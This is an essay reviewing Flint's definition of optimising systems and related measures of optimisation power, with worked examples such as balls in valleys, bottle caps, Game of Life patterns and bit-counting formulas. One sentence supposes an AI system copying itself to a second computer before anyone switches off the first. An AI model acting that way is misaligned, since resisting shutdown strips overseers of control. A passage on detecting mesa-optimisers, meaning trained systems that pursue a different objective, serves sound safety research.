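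Her treatment of the billiard table is more doubtful. On a table with no friction and perfectly elastic collisions, the balls would keep bouncing until each fell into a pocket, though she admits that some might get stuck in a repeating path and need a nudge. She therefore suggests that a real table also tends towards having every ball in a pocket, and that friction is a perturbation that usually prevents it. If we allow this, an optimising system might never reach its target, and it becomes hard to exclude anything. For example, a boulder on a hillside would tend towards the valley, with friction as the perturbation that holds it back.

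A sensible rule would be to treat whatever acts on the system all the time as part of it, and to call only occasional interference a "perturbation". Friction would then be part of the billiard table system, and drag part of the satellite system. The rule won't settle every case, since thrusters that fire once a month could be counted as part of the system or as a perturbation.

She also found that Flint sometimes treats the basin as something to choose. He doesn't count the capped bottle of water as an optimising system, partly because its basin, the states in which all the water is inside, is the same as its target set. She imagines a cap that lets water molecules in but never out. If the bottle stood in a sealed room, all the loose water would eventually end up inside it, yet with Flint's choice of basin this bottle would be excluded for the same reason. Once we have settled the configuration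 space and the target set, we shouldn't also choose the basin, because it is every state from which the system goes to the target. We can then find out by experiment that one cap draws water in and the other doesn't.

### Counting atoms

Shaking a box of 100 coins will nearly always leave between 40 and 60 heads, however the coins were arranged beforehand. If a state records which way up each coin is, more than 96 per cent of all possible states have between 40 and 60 heads, so the target set is almost as large as the basin and the score is about 0.05 bits. If a state records only the number of heads, the target set contains 21 of the 101 possible states and the score is 2.3 bits, even though the coins have behaved in the same way.

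Flint uses the finer way of counting when he excludes the universe from optimising systems because it drifts into disorder. The Johns Hopkins commenter objected that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a *strong* optimiser. Another reader preferred the coarser way of counting because the properties we care about are large-scale. Counted that way, the universe easily qualifies as an optimising system, and so does a metal bar whose temperature evens out.

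The finer count creates a worse problem for systems that Flint wants to include. One reader described a closed container of soil, air and fungal spores in which a mushroom grows. The mushroom looks much more orderly than the soil, but the container's entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale description, has increased. Far more arrangements fit the container's final contents than its initial contents, so the target set is larger than the set of starting states.

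Flint's tree example has the same difficulty. The definition requires the target to be smaller than the *basin*, which contains only arrangements that already include a viable tree or seed. Flint instead compares the target with all the ways to arrange the atoms in a sealed region 100 metres across. Fully grown trees are a tiny fraction of these arrangements, most of which are a hazy gas.

No closed system meets Flint's definition if we describe it in full microscopic detail. The laws of physics are reversible, so two different states never merge into one. A trillion different starting states will still be a trillion different states a year later, and they can't all fit into a smaller target set. Flint asks for closed systems and also wants to describe them by their atoms. Taken literally, these two demands mean that nothing counts as an optimising system, which is the opposite of the worry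 that everything does. The closed chamber with the builders in it can still qualify if the description leaves out some detail, such as the exact motion of every air molecule.

Leaving details out of a description can also make a system seem to converge when it doesn't. Suppose we describe the clock hand by keeping the hours from 1 to 6 separate but grouping 7 to 12 together as "late". Six different starting positions then all lead to "late" six hours afterwards, but only because we have stopped recording where the hand is within those hours. The hand later leaves "late", so it still doesn't count as an optimising system if such a system has to remain in its target set. But if we adopt Flint's suggestion of judging a system only up to some time T, the hand appears to converge.

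*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) explains goals in terms of what the observer leaves out. Reaching a goal means that many initial states lead to a few final ones. The laws of physics never destroy information about a system's initial state, so that information must have moved to something the observer isn't tracking.

Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through from right to left but never back, until all of them are on the left. Each molecule could have started on either side, so in a gas of *n* molecules we lose *n* bits of information about where they began. An observer who looks only at the gas could reasonably describe it as wanting to shrink. But the demon has to remember which side each molecule came from. If we include its memory in the system,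 all the information is still there, the entropy hasn't fallen, and by Samengo's standard there is no goal. (The cap that lets water in but not out is a demon of this kind, and could not work without a memory or a supply of energy.)

The memory of Maxwell's demon eventually fills up, and clearing it takes energy. Samengo infers that anything that reaches its goal repeatedly must take in order and get rid of disorder, as an animal takes in glucose and gives off carbon dioxide and heat. A ball that someone keeps putting back on the slope warms the ground a little each time it settles, and a firm gives off heat and waste as it operates. So the ball and the firm share more than the wording of the definition, although what they share isn't much help in understanding a firm.

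Samengo concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in their own right and are constructions of the observer. This seems too strong, because the observer chooses where to draw the boundary but not whether the entropy inside it falls. Samengo acknowledges something like this, saying that observers ascribe purposes when doing so lets them make accurate predictions with little effort. If the demon sometimes stopped working, an observer who believed that the gas wanted to shrink would make wrong predictions during those periods.

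### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices like these, which they collectively call a reference frame. They say an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice.

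We have to decide, for example, whether a person's stick is part of the person. To find the source of an action, we need a list of possible causes. If our list left out a wrecking ball, the wall it knocked over might seem to be acting by itself. As for goals, Abel and colleagues cite a classic result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to collect numerical rewards. A reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because all the program's options are equally good. This is the constant utility function again, and we need a further principle to exclude it.

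On adaptivity, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. Their example is a rule that assigns an action to every input. The rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

These arguments are purely philosophical so far, because Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. Their examples also don't quite establish that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. On adaptivity, for instance, they claim only that *many* systems are adaptive under one frame and not under another. Other systems may be classified the same way under every sensible frame. And only some of the four choices matter for the broad definition. The source of an action doesn't,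 because Flint doesn't try to identify an optimiser.

Control engineers faced the same problem in the 1960s and kept working despite it. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an encyclopaedia article from that period, accepts that every controller is adaptive in some sense. An adaptive controller selects a control policy to suit the conditions, and the engineer decides what counts as a single policy. Even a simple servo, a device that corrects its own position, is adaptive if we treat each fixed output voltage as a separate policy. According to the article, much of the early controversy arose because engineers classified things differently without saying so. Once they agreed on a point of view, they could use definite procedures to determine how adaptive a controller was.

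In one of the article's examples, someone reverses the sign of a simple servo's input, so its corrections go the wrong way and it starts to oscillate. A human operator doing the same job notices the change and reverses their own responses within half a second. This difference between them remains whether we call both of them adaptive or neither.

AI researchers also make comparisons within a frame. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that we still lack a mathematical definition of a goal but can measure an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. The result depends on the choice of tasks but is still useful for comparing systems on those tasks.

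Rajcic and Søgaard are less optimistic. They ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and point out that we can always make the goal more specific. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, and so can't be objective. But people can check whether a model fits. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both, yet it isn't a matter of opinion. We can settle whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese by swapping the piece for another and seeing what happens, though this won't settle every question about what the mouse wants.

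Velocity depends on the frame of reference too, yet some facts are the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. For optimising systems, the corresponding facts are what happens after a particular push. For example, two people who disagree about whether a billiard table is an optimising system can still agree about where the balls will go after a push.

We can convert between some of the frames with one rule, which is that a system that tends towards a set of states also tends towards any larger set that contains it. So someone who says that a tree tends towards full height and someone who says that it tends towards being over ten metres tall needn't be disagreeing. We could also remove the freedom to choose a target by always naming the smallest set that the system enters and stays in. But billiard balls always come to rest, so a billiard table described by the balls' positions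 and velocities would then count as an optimising system, and Flint would have to give up one of his own examples of a system that isn't one.

That would still leave the boundary and the configuration space to choose. The comparison with velocity is less reassuring here, because physicists rarely gain anything by picking one frame over another, but someone who wants a system to count as optimising, or not to count, can try many descriptions until one gives the answer they want. The best protection is to make them state the description and the target before anyone runs or disturbs the system. Someone who had to name the coin's preferred sequence before the first of 100 tosses would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being right.

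## Balls, black holes and other systems that merely settle

Flint's definition excludes clock hands, but it could still include far too much. One critic argued that it covers leaves, knives, toasters, rocket ships and almost anything else that changes systematically as it ages. Some of these examples meet all of Flint's conditions, but for others the critic ignored one of the conditions.

### The bottle cap

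The best-known example of this kind is older than Flint's definition. In 2018 Daniel Filan wanted a definition that would let people tell whether an algorithm optimises by inspecting it, ideally without running it. He worried that somebody might train an AI system to do well by one measure and unknowingly get a system that itself optimises for a slightly different one. Under one common kind of definition, a thing optimises for an outcome if we get much more of that outcome than we would if the thing didn't exist or had its parts rearranged at random.

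By this standard, a bottle cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle, since the water would probably spill or evaporate without it. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the designer wanted the water to stay in and the cap is just a rigid object.

Definitions of this kind can also leave out things they should include. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which a hidden device would have forced somebody to do what they chose to do anyway. Filan imagines playing the board game Go and trying hard to win, while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind, unnoticed, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or dies. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, because Shin would take over, so by this standard Filan isn't optimising for a win. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case better, at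 least if the opponent is weak. Under Flint's definition, the optimising system is, strictly speaking, the players and the board together, with Shin as a backup.

Flint excludes the capped bottle because its basin is no larger than its target set. We can check this by putting the bottle in a sealed room and considering every way of distributing the water molecules between the bottle and the room. If even one molecule starts outside the bottle, or someone moves it there, an ordinary cap keeps it outside. So the only states that lead to the target set are the ones already in it.

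The one-way cap discussed earlier reverses this result, because every distribution of the water then leads to the target. In a room 30,000 times the volume of the bottle, confining a single molecule to the bottle scores about 15 bits, so even a drop of water would score far more than the square-root program. An open bottle kept very cold would have a similar effect, because vapour would condense in it and stay there. Flint agreed with a reader that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one place would be an optimising system, and compared the container to a ball rolling down a hill.

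Even the ordinary cap is an optimising system in one respect because, as another reader pointed out, it keeps its own shape. A plastic cap springs back when squeezed gently. The target is its original shape, the basin contains all the shapes from which it can recover, and the edge of the basin is the point at which it cracks or stays bent. This meets all of Flint's conditions. The rock on the beach, which Flint excludes, also meets them, since it vibrates briefly when tapped with a hammer and then returns to its old shape unless it breaks. Nearly all solid objects behave like this, so the definition covers even more systems than the critics listed.

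### Six things that seem to settle

| System | Target set | Basin | Disturbances it survives | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | At rest at a low point | Positions inside the ridge, at speeds too low to carry the ball over it | Lifting or flicking the ball | Yes, if we leave out the heat |
| Galaxy with a black hole | All matter in the black hole | Supposedly the whole galaxy | None, for most stars | No, though some of its gas does |
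| Metal bar | The same temperature throughout | Any pattern of temperatures below the melting point | Heating one end | Yes, if we record only temperatures |
| Picked leaf in the sun | Yellow | Any colour from green to yellow | Restoring some of the green | Only with a larger target |
| Knife in use | Blunt | Any sharpness | One sharpening | Barely |
| Animal without food | Almost no body fat | Any weight | One meal | Yes, together with its surroundings |

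The ball counts as an optimising system only because of friction. On a perfectly smooth slope with no air, it would roll back and forth forever. Friction turns its motion into heat, so the system settles only if we leave that heat out of our description.

This is a problem for one of Flint's replies. The critic had suggested that a rotting leaf and a cooling rock were also optimising systems. Flint answered that neither target is small, because in nearly all arrangements of the atoms the leaf has rotted and the rock is as warm as the air. Another reader noticed that the same is true of the ball, because its energy can spread through the ball and the ground in far more ways than it can stay in the ball's motion. So Flint can't use this argument to exclude the rock without also excluding the ball. He seems willing to be lenient, though, since he told the critic that a billiard table qualifies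 if the target is every arrangement in which the balls are at rest.

The metal bar clearly qualifies if we describe it only by its temperatures. Suppose we divide an insulated bar into ten sections and record the temperature of each to the nearest degree, from 0 to 99. There are 10²⁰ possible patterns, and 100 of them are uniform, so the bar scores about 60 bits, slightly more than the square-root program. The reader who suggested the bar also thought it was harder to disable than an AI system. A bar with a small piece missing still conducts heat, but damage to a tiny part of a computer can stop the AI.

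The black hole is a less convincing example. A reader, passing on an example from the AI researcher Ramana Kumar, asked Flint whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimises for a really big black hole. Flint said that it does. But the black hole at the centre of our galaxy has less than a hundredth of one per cent of the mass of the galaxy's stars, and almost all of those stars orbit without getting any closer to it. A push would move a star into a slightly different orbit, like the satellite that Flint excludes. Some of the gas near the black hole does qualify, because friction makes it spiral inwards and would still do so after a push. Flint was more careful about a large planet surrounded by small ones, which he counted only if the small ones eventually end up in the large one.

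Yellow is only a stage that a picked leaf passes through before it turns brown and crumbles. The example works if the target is "no longer green", because any chlorophyll that someone managed to put back would break down again.

A knife stays sharp in a drawer, so the system has to include a cook who keeps using it and never sharpens it. If a visitor sharpens it once, it goes blunt again. But the target, a blunt knife, may not be a small share of the possible states. If the edge can be anything up to 50 micrometres wide and we call the knife blunt above 10, then four-fifths of the possible widths are blunt, and the knife scores only a third of a bit.

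Flint's definition doesn't imply that the starving animal is a "low-body-mass optimizer", as the critic calls it. The system that tends towards thinness is the animal together with a place that has no food, and a single meal only delays the outcome. The animal itself is trying to avoid getting thin, and would eat if someone left food out every day. The combined system does fit the definition, and it is a useful warning that a system can tend towards a state that its only agent is trying to avoid.

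The critic's general claim about things that change with age goes too far. A spaceship leaving Earth gets steadily further away, but if someone moves it back a thousand kilometres, it stays a thousand kilometres behind where it would have been. It eventually passes any given distance, but the region beyond that distance is most of space, not a small target. But the critic's list also includes a program that shows a welcome message only the first time someone opens it. The program records that the user has seen the message, and if somebody erases the record, it shows the message once more and makes a new one. This program has two states and settles in one of them, so it qualifies with a score of one bit.

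### The Game of Life

Such claims are easier to check in a world with exact rules. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) uses one that the mathematician John Conway invented, an endless grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

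Krakovna and Kumar match some of Flint's examples with patterns on this grid:

| Flint's example | Pattern in the Game of Life | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped bottle | Block, a two-by-two square that never changes | No |
| Satellite | Glider, a group of five cells that travels diagonally | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, a stationary pattern that destroys gliders and regains its shape | Yes |
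| Ball in a valley, with a robot to help it down | An imaginary eater that moves around looking for patterns to consume | Yes |

To define robustness precisely, they place a pattern in some surroundings, called a *context*, and let the rules run. The pattern is robust for a target set within a set of contexts if the board reaches the target from every one of them. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Nothing outside the board intervenes during the run, so any disturbance has to be part of the context from the start, such as a glider on course to hit the pattern 50 steps later.

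Their verdict on the block is doubtful for the same reason as Flint's verdict on the bottle cap. Deleting one of the block's four cells leaves an empty corner with exactly three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. Adding a live cell directly beside the block instead makes everything die out within four steps. The block therefore recovers from some disturbances but not others, which is all that Flint requires.

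Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimising system too, because a stray live cell dies and leaves the board empty again. They withdrew the example when they realised that every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason, since a lone cell far from the pattern dies without affecting it.

A reader replied that this was fine as long as we can separate the independent parts of a world. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe tends towards that collision whatever people on Earth do, so we can attribute the tendency to the planets and analyse the people separately. Likewise, we can attribute the lone cell's death to the empty region around it. We could test this by removing the distant pattern and seeing whether the cell still dies. But this test resembles the kind of definition Filan criticised, and it would fail if there were a backup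 like Shin Jinseo.

The same reader doubted that death or high entropy could be a target at all, since there are too many ways to be dead. One of the authors answered that they had meant only the empty board, which is a single state. In a ten-by-ten area of an otherwise empty board, 5,051 patterns have at most two live cells, and all of them lead to the empty board, which gives a score of at least 12 bits. But most large patterns leave blocks and other small remnants when they break down, and if all such boards count as dead, the target is enormous. The author agreed that death in this wider sense might be too large to count as a target.

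Krakovna and Kumar can't settle the matter because they haven't found a clearly correct way to measure the size of a target. They consider counting its states, counting live cells and measuring the length of the description it needs. Without some limit on the target's size, their definition of robustness excludes nothing, because every pattern immediately achieves the target of being wherever someone put it.

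They do distinguish between *achieving* a target, which means reaching it at some point, and *fixing* it, which means eventually reaching it and staying there. This helps with the leaf, which achieves yellow but doesn't fix it. Their definition of robustness requires only that a pattern achieve its target, though they note that the two are equivalent for targets that a system never leaves once it reaches them.

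Systems settle more easily in the Game of Life than in physics. Thousands of different boards can all become empty, and you can't tell from the empty grid which board it started as. *consider using reversible automata for alignment research* recommends studying worlds whose rules can also run backwards, as the laws of physics can. A world like this with finitely many states cycles through them like the clock hand, so no optimisation in it can last. So although the eater is good evidence about what Flint's definition covers, it is weaker evidence about how physical things settle.

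### Accepting the ball

Flint mainly responds to such examples by accepting them. He agrees that a black hole doesn't seem alive and doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles, and concludes that his definition is not yet a good definition of agency. Excluding everything without an agent would also bring back the idea of a separate optimiser, which he deliberately left out.

Dovetail's similar view of attractors is mainly one person's. Altair explains in *About this wiki* that a single author writes all of the wiki's pages and that other members of the group have their own beliefs. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, a system optimises when it moves up some ranking of its states, whether or not it has feelings or preferences. A ball rolling downhill fits this definition because it moves up a ranking that puts lower positions first.

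If balls are optimisers, we still need to explain why they are so unimpressive. *Draft* measures optimisation by how surprising the outcome is to an observer. Its probes rolling together surprises only people who don't know that the planet has craters, but the rocket's return to Earth doesn't surprise the engineers who built it either. Surprise depends on what the observer knows, so it doesn't explain why a rocket is more interesting than a ball.

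The critic who raised the leaf and the toaster also has a more practical objection. The critic thinks the main use of a formal definition may be to detect *mesa-optimisation*, the outcome Filan feared, in which training produces a system that does its own optimising. A detector that also flagged leaves and toasters would be little use. Software contains many similar cases. One reader suggested that the average size of a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) might settle into a fixed range, and asked how we would tell this apart from something worrying.

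A detector with many false alarms could still be useful as a first filter. Suppose a large program has 100,000 parts, of which 1,000 settle and one is dangerous. If the dangerous part is among the 1,000, flagging them makes the search a hundred times smaller. But Flint's definition might miss the dangerous part. The definition excludes the program that finds √2 by algebra, and a powerful AI system could similarly work out a complete plan in one pass, without correcting itself. So the definition seems both too broad and too narrow for this purpose.

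The critic then proposed a narrower definition, based on whether a short change could give a thing a different objective. But the critic doubted that the label matters much, because an alien drone that conquered planets by pure reflex would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as an optimiser.

### What every member has in common

If the class is this wide, its usefulness depends on what we can infer about all its members. Flint's claim that every basin has an edge is less informative than it sounds. The program with the welcome message has only two states under our description, and both are in the basin, so there is no edge. There is an edge only if we widen the description to include states in which someone has deleted the program. Every physical object can break, so it has an edge of that sort whether or not it is an optimising system.

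If slightly different starting points lead to similar behaviour for a while, a system that starts just inside the edge of its basin takes a long time to reach the target. This is because a system that starts exactly on the edge never reaches the target, and one that starts just inside behaves in nearly the same way for a long time. Zero, for example, is on the edge of the basin around √2. The square-root program takes about 580 steps to get from 0.001 to 0.1, but about 1,450 to get there from 0.000001. A ball placed almost on top of a smooth ridge is also slow to roll away.

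If a system starts taking longer to recover from disturbances, it may be getting close to the point where it would no longer recover. The sign isn't conclusive, because a ball also rolls back slowly on a gentle slope. Someone looking after a lake or a power grid could still use this warning without fully understanding the mechanism, which is a good reason to study very different systems together.

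Knowing that something is an optimising system isn't enough for someone who has to deal with an agent. When we push a ball towards the ridge of its valley, it does nothing to make the next push less effective. A firm that hears its supplier is in trouble can sign a contract with another one, and an AI system might copy itself to a second computer before anyone switches off the first. Both would be responding to a push by making later pushes less effective, and we couldn't have predicted this just from knowing that they are optimising systems.

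## Ranking optimising systems by degree

Flint says that the ball optimises only weakly. He compares it with an imagined robot that moves the ball to the bottom of the valley. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling by itself, but the robot would lift it over. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, and ranks a system higher the more kinds of disturbance it can overcome.

Optimising systems can be ranked by **robustness**, which is how many dimensions of the system someone can disturb, and by how much in each, without ending its tendency towards the target set. **Duality** is how far we can divide the system into an "engine" that does the optimising and an object it optimises. **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it equally robust.

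| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Survives changes to the ball's position and speed | Doubtful | Practically none |
| The same, with the robot | Also survives barriers | High: robot and ball | High: one flipped sign in the code sends the ball to the highest point |
| Robot moving a vase | Survives someone moving the vase | High: robot and vase | High: a few memory registers hold the destination |
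| Tree | Survives losing branches, or even its trunk | Low | In between |

Flint points out that adding a robot also makes a system more fragile, because a single wrong bit can disable the robot. This applies more to the vase than to the ball. The vase stays where it is if its robot breaks down. If the valley robot breaks down and stays out of the way, the ball still rolls to the bottom whenever there is no barrier, so the system is no worse than it was without the robot.

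The tree's middling score for retargetability depends on its age. Flint says that changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. But every tree that grows from a seed begins as a single cell, and changing one gene at that stage could be enough.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is hard to score for duality. Flint says that a system with high duality may survive changes to the object but not to the engine. The ball still reaches the bottom if we move it, but not if we dig a ditch across the slope, so by that test the valley looks like an engine, though few people would want to call it one.

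In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar find duality and retargetability hard to tell apart, and define only retargetability. They call a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it achieve that goal robustly in the same surroundings. One of their examples is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders. We can rotate the gun to fire into any quarter of the board. Rotation is a small change if we measure the length of its description, but a large one if we count the cells that differ.

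Some systems rank high on one scale and low on the other. The machine that resets the pins in a bowling alley is clearly separate from the pins, but we would have to rebuild the machine to make it set them in a square. We can retarget a tree at the single-cell stage, but we can't divide it into an engine and an object.

### The liver

Filan asked whether a liver optimises its owner's income, a question about duality that Flint declined to answer. Filan has since explained that a liver does optimise for something, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body's condition steady, but it doesn't optimise for income.

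In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair suggests a way to find the engine. We change one small region of the system at a time, run it again, and say the optimiser is wherever a change stops the optimisation. In a person who earns a living, this test picks out the brain, but also the heart and the liver, because it finds whatever the process needs, including parts that don't steer it. Altair notices a similar problem in the Game of Life, where changing some empty cells could create a glider that destroys the optimiser, although nobody would say those cells were part of it.

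Retargetability separates the liver from the brain better. Some changes to a person's brain would make them work as skilfully at giving money away as they now do at earning it, whereas changes to the liver mostly make the person healthier or sicker.

The test can also miss an engine. One of Flint's readers pointed out that a well-built AI system should keep working if a server fails or some of its data is corrupted, and ideally even if its code contains small bugs. No single region of such a system would be fragile, so the test would find no engine, although the AI is plainly what steers the rest. The test fails for the same reason on Filan's Go player, who has a hidden master as backup. Flint agreed with the reader that duality is a poor guide to whether a system contains something like an AI.

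Another reader proposed measuring how well a part's present state predicts its own next state, after accounting for what can be predicted from its surroundings. The atoms of a robot score highly, but presumably so do the atoms of the vase, which will be in the same place a second from now unless the robot moves them. The measure may be a good way to find separate objects, but it doesn't identify which of them is optimising.

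### Counting bits

The best-known attempt to put a single number on optimisation is older than Flint's essay. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes, counts those that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divides by the total:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

The second-best outcome of eight scores 2 bits, because a random choice would do at least as well a quarter of the time. If the outcomes aren't equally likely without optimisation, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good, instead of counting them.

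Yudkowsky's formula closely resembles the score that Flint suggested for the rock in the box, log₂(basin ÷ target). The two agree when every possible state is in the basin and the states in the target set rank equal first, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. If a room has 30,000 times the volume of a bottle and somebody prefers the water to be in the bottle, Yudkowsky's formula gives a bottle cap about 15 bits for each molecule it keeps in, while Flint's score gives it zero. Yudkowsky's formula also gives partial credit for near misses, whereas Flint's score counts only whether a system reaches the target set.

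For the following systems, the two measures give the same answer:

| System | Possible states | Target states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | 1,000 positions | 1 | 10.0 |
| The same, with the robot | 1,000 positions | 1 | 10.0 |
| Robot moving a vase | 10,000 squares of floor | 1 | 13.3 |
| Metal bar of 20 segments, each at one of 10 temperatures | 10²⁰ patterns | 10 | 63.1 |

The bar comes out far ahead of the robots, which almost everyone would find more interesting. It scores so highly because it has many parts and brings all of them into line. With 40 segments it would score about 130 bits, although heat would be flowing through it in exactly the same way. A robot that put five vases in their proper places would score about 66 bits and narrowly beat the shorter bar. So the measure does track something real, which is how much of the world ends up in a particular arrangement.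 It takes no account of how hard the arrangement was to achieve, and anyone can raise the score by describing the bar more finely. (Dummy dimensions raise it even more cheaply.)

The valley robot scores no higher than the ball because the description includes no obstacles. Suppose we add ten obstacles, each of which may be present or absent, and any of which would stop the ball wherever it started. There are now 1,024 combinations of obstacles for each position of the ball, and the target set contains the 1,024 states in which the ball is at the bottom. With the robot, all 1,024,000 states lead to the target, and the score is still 10 bits. Without it, the ball reaches the bottom only if there are no obstacles or it is already there, which covers 2,023 states, and the score falls to about 1 bit. A single number can therefore distinguish the robot from the ball if we describe both systems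 in terms of the obstacles they might meet, but the result then depends largely on which obstacles we choose.

Besides using the number, Yudkowsky says we should describe something as optimising only if we have no better description. He thinks the description is most useful when we can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. This would exclude the bar, since a physicist can calculate its temperatures at every moment along the way. But whether something counts as an optimiser would then depend on who is predicting. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as optimisers either.

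### Effort and time

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared a program that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many hills. If the landscapes are the same size and the summits equally rare, both programs get the same score under Yudkowsky's formula, although the second seems more powerful. Another commenter complained that the formula ignores the number of attempts and mostly reflects the size of the problem.

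Yudkowsky replied that these are questions about effort, which depends on who is searching. A mind far beyond ours might find chess no harder than letting water run downhill. This is a fair reason to keep effort out of the definition, but leaving it out means we can't use the score to judge which systems are impressive. Yudkowsky accepts this, and thinks a measure of how impressive something is to humans would have to include a good deal about humans.

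Dividing by time is easier. Altair proposes reserving "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Suppose the ball takes ten seconds to reach the bottom, and a bar one metre long takes an hour to even out. The ball then scores 1 bit per second and the bar less than a fiftieth of that, which reverses their order. But heat spreads through a bar in a time proportional to the square of its length, so a one-centimetre bar of the same metal would need about a third of a second and score about 175 bits per second. A crew that takes six months to build a house would probably score lower than this small bar.

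Altair also suggests plotting the score over time. An agent may accept a worse position now for a better one later, as when a firm spends its savings on a factory, so a curve that dips before it rises could be a weak sign of an agent. It is weak because a ball with enough speed to roll over a small hump and down into a deeper part of the valley produces the same kind of curve.

### Later measures

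Yudkowsky's formula scores an outcome, but Flint was interested in change, so in *Draft* Altair subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's score. A ball that starts halfway up the ranking of positions already has 1 bit, so it gains 9 bits by reaching the bottom, which scores 10.

Some systems move up a ranking by default, so Altair subtracts the average gain from a set of other starting points. The result can help show whether one run was exceptional, but it can't rank whole systems, because it averages to zero over all the runs in the set, whether the system is a ball, a bar or a robot. To measure what the valley robot contributes, we have to compare the valley with and without it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes this kind of comparison, using a reference agent that does nothing as the baseline. This method requires us to know first which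 part of the system is the agent.

According to the same essay, a ranking of states also leaves open when to score the system, and how to combine scores from different times if the system never settles. Chance is a further difficulty, because a ranking shows that one outcome is better than another but not by how much.

*Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees a utility of 3. Another gives an even chance of 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Yudkowsky's formula gives the first action 0.58 bits and the second 0.79, so the action that is worse on average scores higher.

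They hoped to find a measure that did for optimisation what Claude Shannon's theory did for information. It should vary smoothly and shouldn't depend on the units or the zero point of the utility function. It should be zero when an action leaves average utility unchanged, and higher when average utility is higher. An action that randomises between two others should score the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each. They proved that any measure meeting these conditions is just average utility on an adjusted scale. They take this as fairly strong evidence that no interesting measure exists, though it doesn't quite rule one out, since the adjustment could be subtle.

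Scott Garrabrant's suggestion drops the condition about averaging. It defines the amount of optimisation as the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would have produced a result at least as good, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't count. MacDermott and Oldenziel measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their form of it is infinite if an equally good result would require ruling out something that was possible by default. A ball that is certain to reach the one best position therefore scores infinity, and so does a bar that is certain to end up uniform, if only uniform patterns count as best. Swapping the two distributions in the formula makes the scores finite, but they are again 10 and 63 bits.

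A single number works better when only one goal is involved. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimising power as a single parameter. At zero, every state keeps its initial probability. As the parameter increases, probability moves towards the states the system values most. In an example with four states, only the best state has more than its initial probability when the parameter is 10. This suits the paper, which examines what happens to the things humans value as a system optimises harder for something else. But in the exponential version of the model, doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling the power, so the parameter means little when comparing a ball and a bar, which have different goals and no common unit of value.

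*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that applies to causal models and to Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and its environment responds. The measure can score behaviour against a known utility function or a whole class of possible ones, and the paper supplies algorithms for calculating it. Unlike Flint's definition, it isn't meant to cover balls. To score a ball as a decision process, someone would first have to decide which of its movements were actions, and Flint designed his definition to avoid that kind of division.

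### Several scales or one

Flint's three scales keep the metal bar from ranking highest. It is robust, but it has no obvious engine, and no tiny change will give it a different target. The vase robot ranks above it on both of those scales.

The drawback is that many pairs of systems can no longer be ranked. A tree recovers from damage that would disable the robot, but the robot is much easier to retarget. To say which is the stronger optimiser overall, we would have to decide how to weigh robustness against retargetability, and that depends on what we want to know. Someone who may need to switch a system off will care most about its robustness, while someone who may need to correct its goal will care more about whether they can retarget it.

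Even robustness may not be a single scale. Altair doubts that it has one intuitive measure, because changes in position and momentum have different units. Altair suggests choosing a probability distribution over the things that might go wrong and averaging the system's performance over it. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) does something similar for sets of states. It defines a set's robustness as the average long-run probability of finding the system there when it can start in any state. It also measures how likely the system is to stay in the set (sustainability) and how likely it is to return after leaving (resilience). Water in a capped bottle has high sustainability and no resilience, which captures Flint's reason for excluding it fairly well. But a set that contains every possible state gets the highest robustness, so we would still need a separate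 measure of the target's size.

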